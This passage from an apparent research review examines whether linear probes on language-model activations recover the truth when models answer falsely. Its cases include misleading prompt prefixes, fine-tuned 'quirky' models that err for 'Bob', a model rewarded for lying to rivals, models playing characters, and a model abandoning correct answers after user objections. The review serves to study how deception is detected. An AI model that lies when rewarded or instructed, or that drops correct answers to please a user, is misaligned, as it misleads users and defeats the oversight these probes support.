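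| Source of the false answer | Answer to a neutral prompt | Answer a probe for the model's knowledge should favour | What the probe might follow instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Also false | The false one | Signs that the model is unsure |
| Instruction or reward | True | The true one | The answer the task calls for |
| Simulated speaker | True | The true one | The speaker's view |

These cases need different tests. When the model is sincerely wrong, scoring the probe against the facts measures the model's ignorance as well as the probe's quality, because a probe can only read what the model encodes. If the model was instructed or rewarded to answer falsely, the test needs evidence that it gives the right answer in other contexts. If the model is simulating a speaker, the test needs both true and false answers under that speaker's prompt, because otherwise a probe can score well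 just by detecting the speaker.

### Misleading prefixes

Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers in front of their prompts, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the pattern and answer the next question wrongly too. This worked on UnifiedQA. The accuracies are percentages:

| UnifiedQA | Ordinary prompt | With misleading prefix |
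|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers (calibrated zero-shot) | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on encoder activations | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS on decoder activations | 81.0 | 73.5 |

With the prefix, CCS on the encoder was 12.9 points more accurate than the model's output. The two must therefore have differed on at least 12.9% of the questions, so CCS was clearly not copying the output. On the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS lost nearly as much accuracy as the model did.

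It is less clear that the prefix made the model suppress knowledge of the right answer. Burns and colleagues found that prefixes with correct answers had similar effects, so accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual. On film reviews, the prefix shifted the model's most probable next words away from "positive" and "negative" towards irrelevant ones, including many numbers, which looks more like confusion. The other five models' accuracy changed by only −2.8 to +3.2 points, leaving little gap to study. Burns and colleagues say they didn't test CCS on models that actively lie because they knew of no suitable setup.

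### Models that err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a more controlled gap. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of error when it contained "Bob". (EleutherAI's tests of VINC used models of this kind.)

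Bob's errors follow rules that a confused person might use. He accepts a sum if it equals the correct one with the first digit increased by one. He thinks a region's most populous city is its capital. His answers are sometimes right as a result, so a probe can't recover the truth just by reversing them.

The main test copies the situation in which people would need a probe. It trains the probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where people can check the answers, and then applies it to the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. Mallen and colleagues report the share of the knowledge gap that the probe recovers:

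share recovered = (AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is 0.53, the average AUROC against the truth for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling is 0.87, the average for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap.

| Method | Training data | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
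| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy, labelled | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | Alice, easy, labelled | 72% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice, easy, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| PCA on contrast differences | Alice, easy | 54% |
| PCA on contrast differences | All examples | 36% |
| CCS | All examples | 15% |

When the questions didn't also get harder, the best method recovered 89%. So these models still encoded much of the truth while giving Bob's answers, and probes trained without any Bob prompts could detect it. A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98%, which shows that the models encoded almost all of the information.

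CCS and PCA did worse than supervised probes on the same contrast pairs. They also did worse when trained on all the examples, including hard ones that nobody could label in practice. Using such examples is the main reason to have an unsupervised method, but Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. One possible reason is that Bob's answers, like the truth, give the two halves of a contrast pair opposite values, so adding his prompts strengthens a competing feature.

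When the two methods worked well on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked on Bob's too and rarely tracked the model's output instead. Supervised probes were less predictable, especially in later layers, where some tracked the output. In middle layers, they usually tracked the truth. This agrees with the encoder and decoder results for UnifiedQA. But CCS was sensitive to the choice of prompt templates. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single template and none with a mixture, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

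Mallen and colleagues also ran the transfer in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and applying them in Alice's contexts. These probes didn't switch to the correct answers the model gave there. This suggests that activations also contain Bob's rule when the model isn't using it, so the truth isn't the only feature that persists across contexts.

The experiment also doesn't clearly belong in one row of the table of false answers. Several of its prompts ask whether "Bob" *thinks* a city is a capital, so a false "Yes" may accurately report Bob's opinion. These models therefore resemble simulated speakers at least as much as liars.

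### Rewarding a model for false answers

In these experiments, a probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the truth or the model's upcoming answer, since the two coincide there. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out what this ambiguity does to the results. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the speaker is either an ally or a rival. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the bit and for telling a rival the opposite. With allies, "the bit is 1" and "the rewarded answer is 1" are the same label in every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the labels are opposites, so for a probe trained only on allies

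AUROC for the rewarded answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B in this way until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the rewarded answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of prompt with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. An AUROC near 0 is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

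Validation on honest prompts doesn't reveal the problem. For one Llama-3.1-8B prompt, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on another prompt and then frozen. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Contrast pairs also wouldn't show whether the probe tracks truth or the rewarded answer. Switching between "1" and "0" at the end of a rival prompt flips the values of both "this is true" and "this is the rewarded answer", so both satisfy the consistency rule. Jayabahu used only supervised probes.

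His prompts state the bit outright, so the successful probe may just read a copy of it. He also tried prompts in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed.

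Information that a probe can read from a model's activations also doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer. Pushing the rewarded Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would output "True" or "False" under each of three prompts. It interprets this as a sign that deception changes the choice of word late in the network and leaves the factual signal intact. But if a model perfectly follows an instruction to lie, its output is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that detects either one can then predict the other, so success doesn't show which one the probe detects.

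### Playing a character

von Klinski and colleagues studied simulated speakers directly. They gave three models 15 characters to play, among them a flat-earther, a Party member from *1984* and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, and kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts this default answer, even when it fits the character. Their reason is practical, since a user reads the same false claim either way. A probe that followed the character's view would fail their test without being wrong about the character.

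If every true answer follows an assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, a probe can pass this test just by detecting the character. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They ran three further tests, in which the true answer was less likely than the false one, the character had a false belief that it didn't have to express, or the true answer broke an instruction. In the last test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

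These are AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer unlikely | Character believes the false answer | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| PCA on honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
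| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Simple statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the most damaging because the first four probes almost always gave the higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. Much of what they detected was therefore compliance. In a related result, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of their five kinds of truth did poorly on statements whose truth goes against what the user expects.

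The probe in the bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so the model can't both comply and answer truthfully, much as on Jayabahu's rival prompts. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. The 0.98 under a shared character prompt is better evidence, because its training data include no characters of this kind. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The study didn't include CCS.

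### After the user pushes back

Conversations offer another way to test whether a probe tracks the truth, because a model may keep or change its answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a supervised probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then froze the probe and used it to score the model's next answer. Between the two answers, the user asked again, agreed, or objected, sometimes supplying a right or wrong answer.

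On 200 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 65 of its errors when the user stated the right answer, 12 when the user objected without giving an alternative, and none when the user asked again. The objections also led it to change 71 correct answers to wrong ones.

The probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38 on average when Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again. It rose by 0.64 when the model adopted the right answer from the user, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked it out of a correct one. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. The rise on repeated errors is evidence that the score doesn't measure truth, but the other two changes are what a truth probe should show. The 0.64 rise also doesn't fit Tran's conclusion well, because the model had just changed those answers.

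On held-out questions, the rise on repeated errors held up in only two of the six models, at 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. It occurred in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when the probe scored questions from its own training set. But a probe that has fitted those questions already gives the wrong answers very low scores, so almost any change in the activations will raise them. Tran ran no interventions, so the study can't show whether the feature influences the answer.

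The repeated errors appear to be sincere, with no sign that the model was withholding the right answer. 81 errors persisted when the question was repeated once. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of these, whereas stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. However, the model had some information about its own reliability. When given the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, compared with 62% of those it had answered correctly twice.

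After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness on held-out questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The AUROC from asking the model whether its answer was true barely changed, going from 0.85 to 0.86. So a probe that works on first answers needs testing again on later ones. Earlier experiments similarly showed that irrelevant premises can change a truth score.

### What a disagreement supports

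A disagreement between probe and output is a reason to check the answer. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than the model, provided that the two make different errors. Suppose that the model answers 95% of yes–no questions correctly, the probe 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5%

of the questions. The model is wrong in 4.25 of those 18.5 percentage points, or about 23% of the disagreements, compared with 5% overall. The check catches most of the errors, but in any single disagreement the model is still more likely to be right than the probe. When they agree, the model is wrong less than 1% of the time. That reassurance disappears if the probe copies the output, because they would then agree on the errors too.

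One can also look for unusual activations without deciding which answer is true. Mallen and colleagues combined the scores of probes at every layer and measured how far each example lay from Alice's easy questions. With supervised probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method may also flag harmless changes of context, since its reference examples all come from Alice.

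A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer isn't enough to show that the model is lying. The probe might be wrong, for instance because it tracks an opinion stated in the prompt, as some did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Or the model might be reporting a character's view, as the quirky models may do with Bob's. Asking the same question in a neutral context can help. If the model then gives the answer the probe favoured, something in the original prompt probably changed the output. Users should also have tested the probe on labelled examples where the truth differs from the answer the prompt calls for. Jayabahu notes that such examples may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

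If the neutral answer is also false, the model may be mistaken, or it may encode the right answer but give the same false one in every context. None of these experiments can distinguish the two cases. The models tested all answer correctly in some context, which is how the experimenters know that the models have knowledge for the probe to find.
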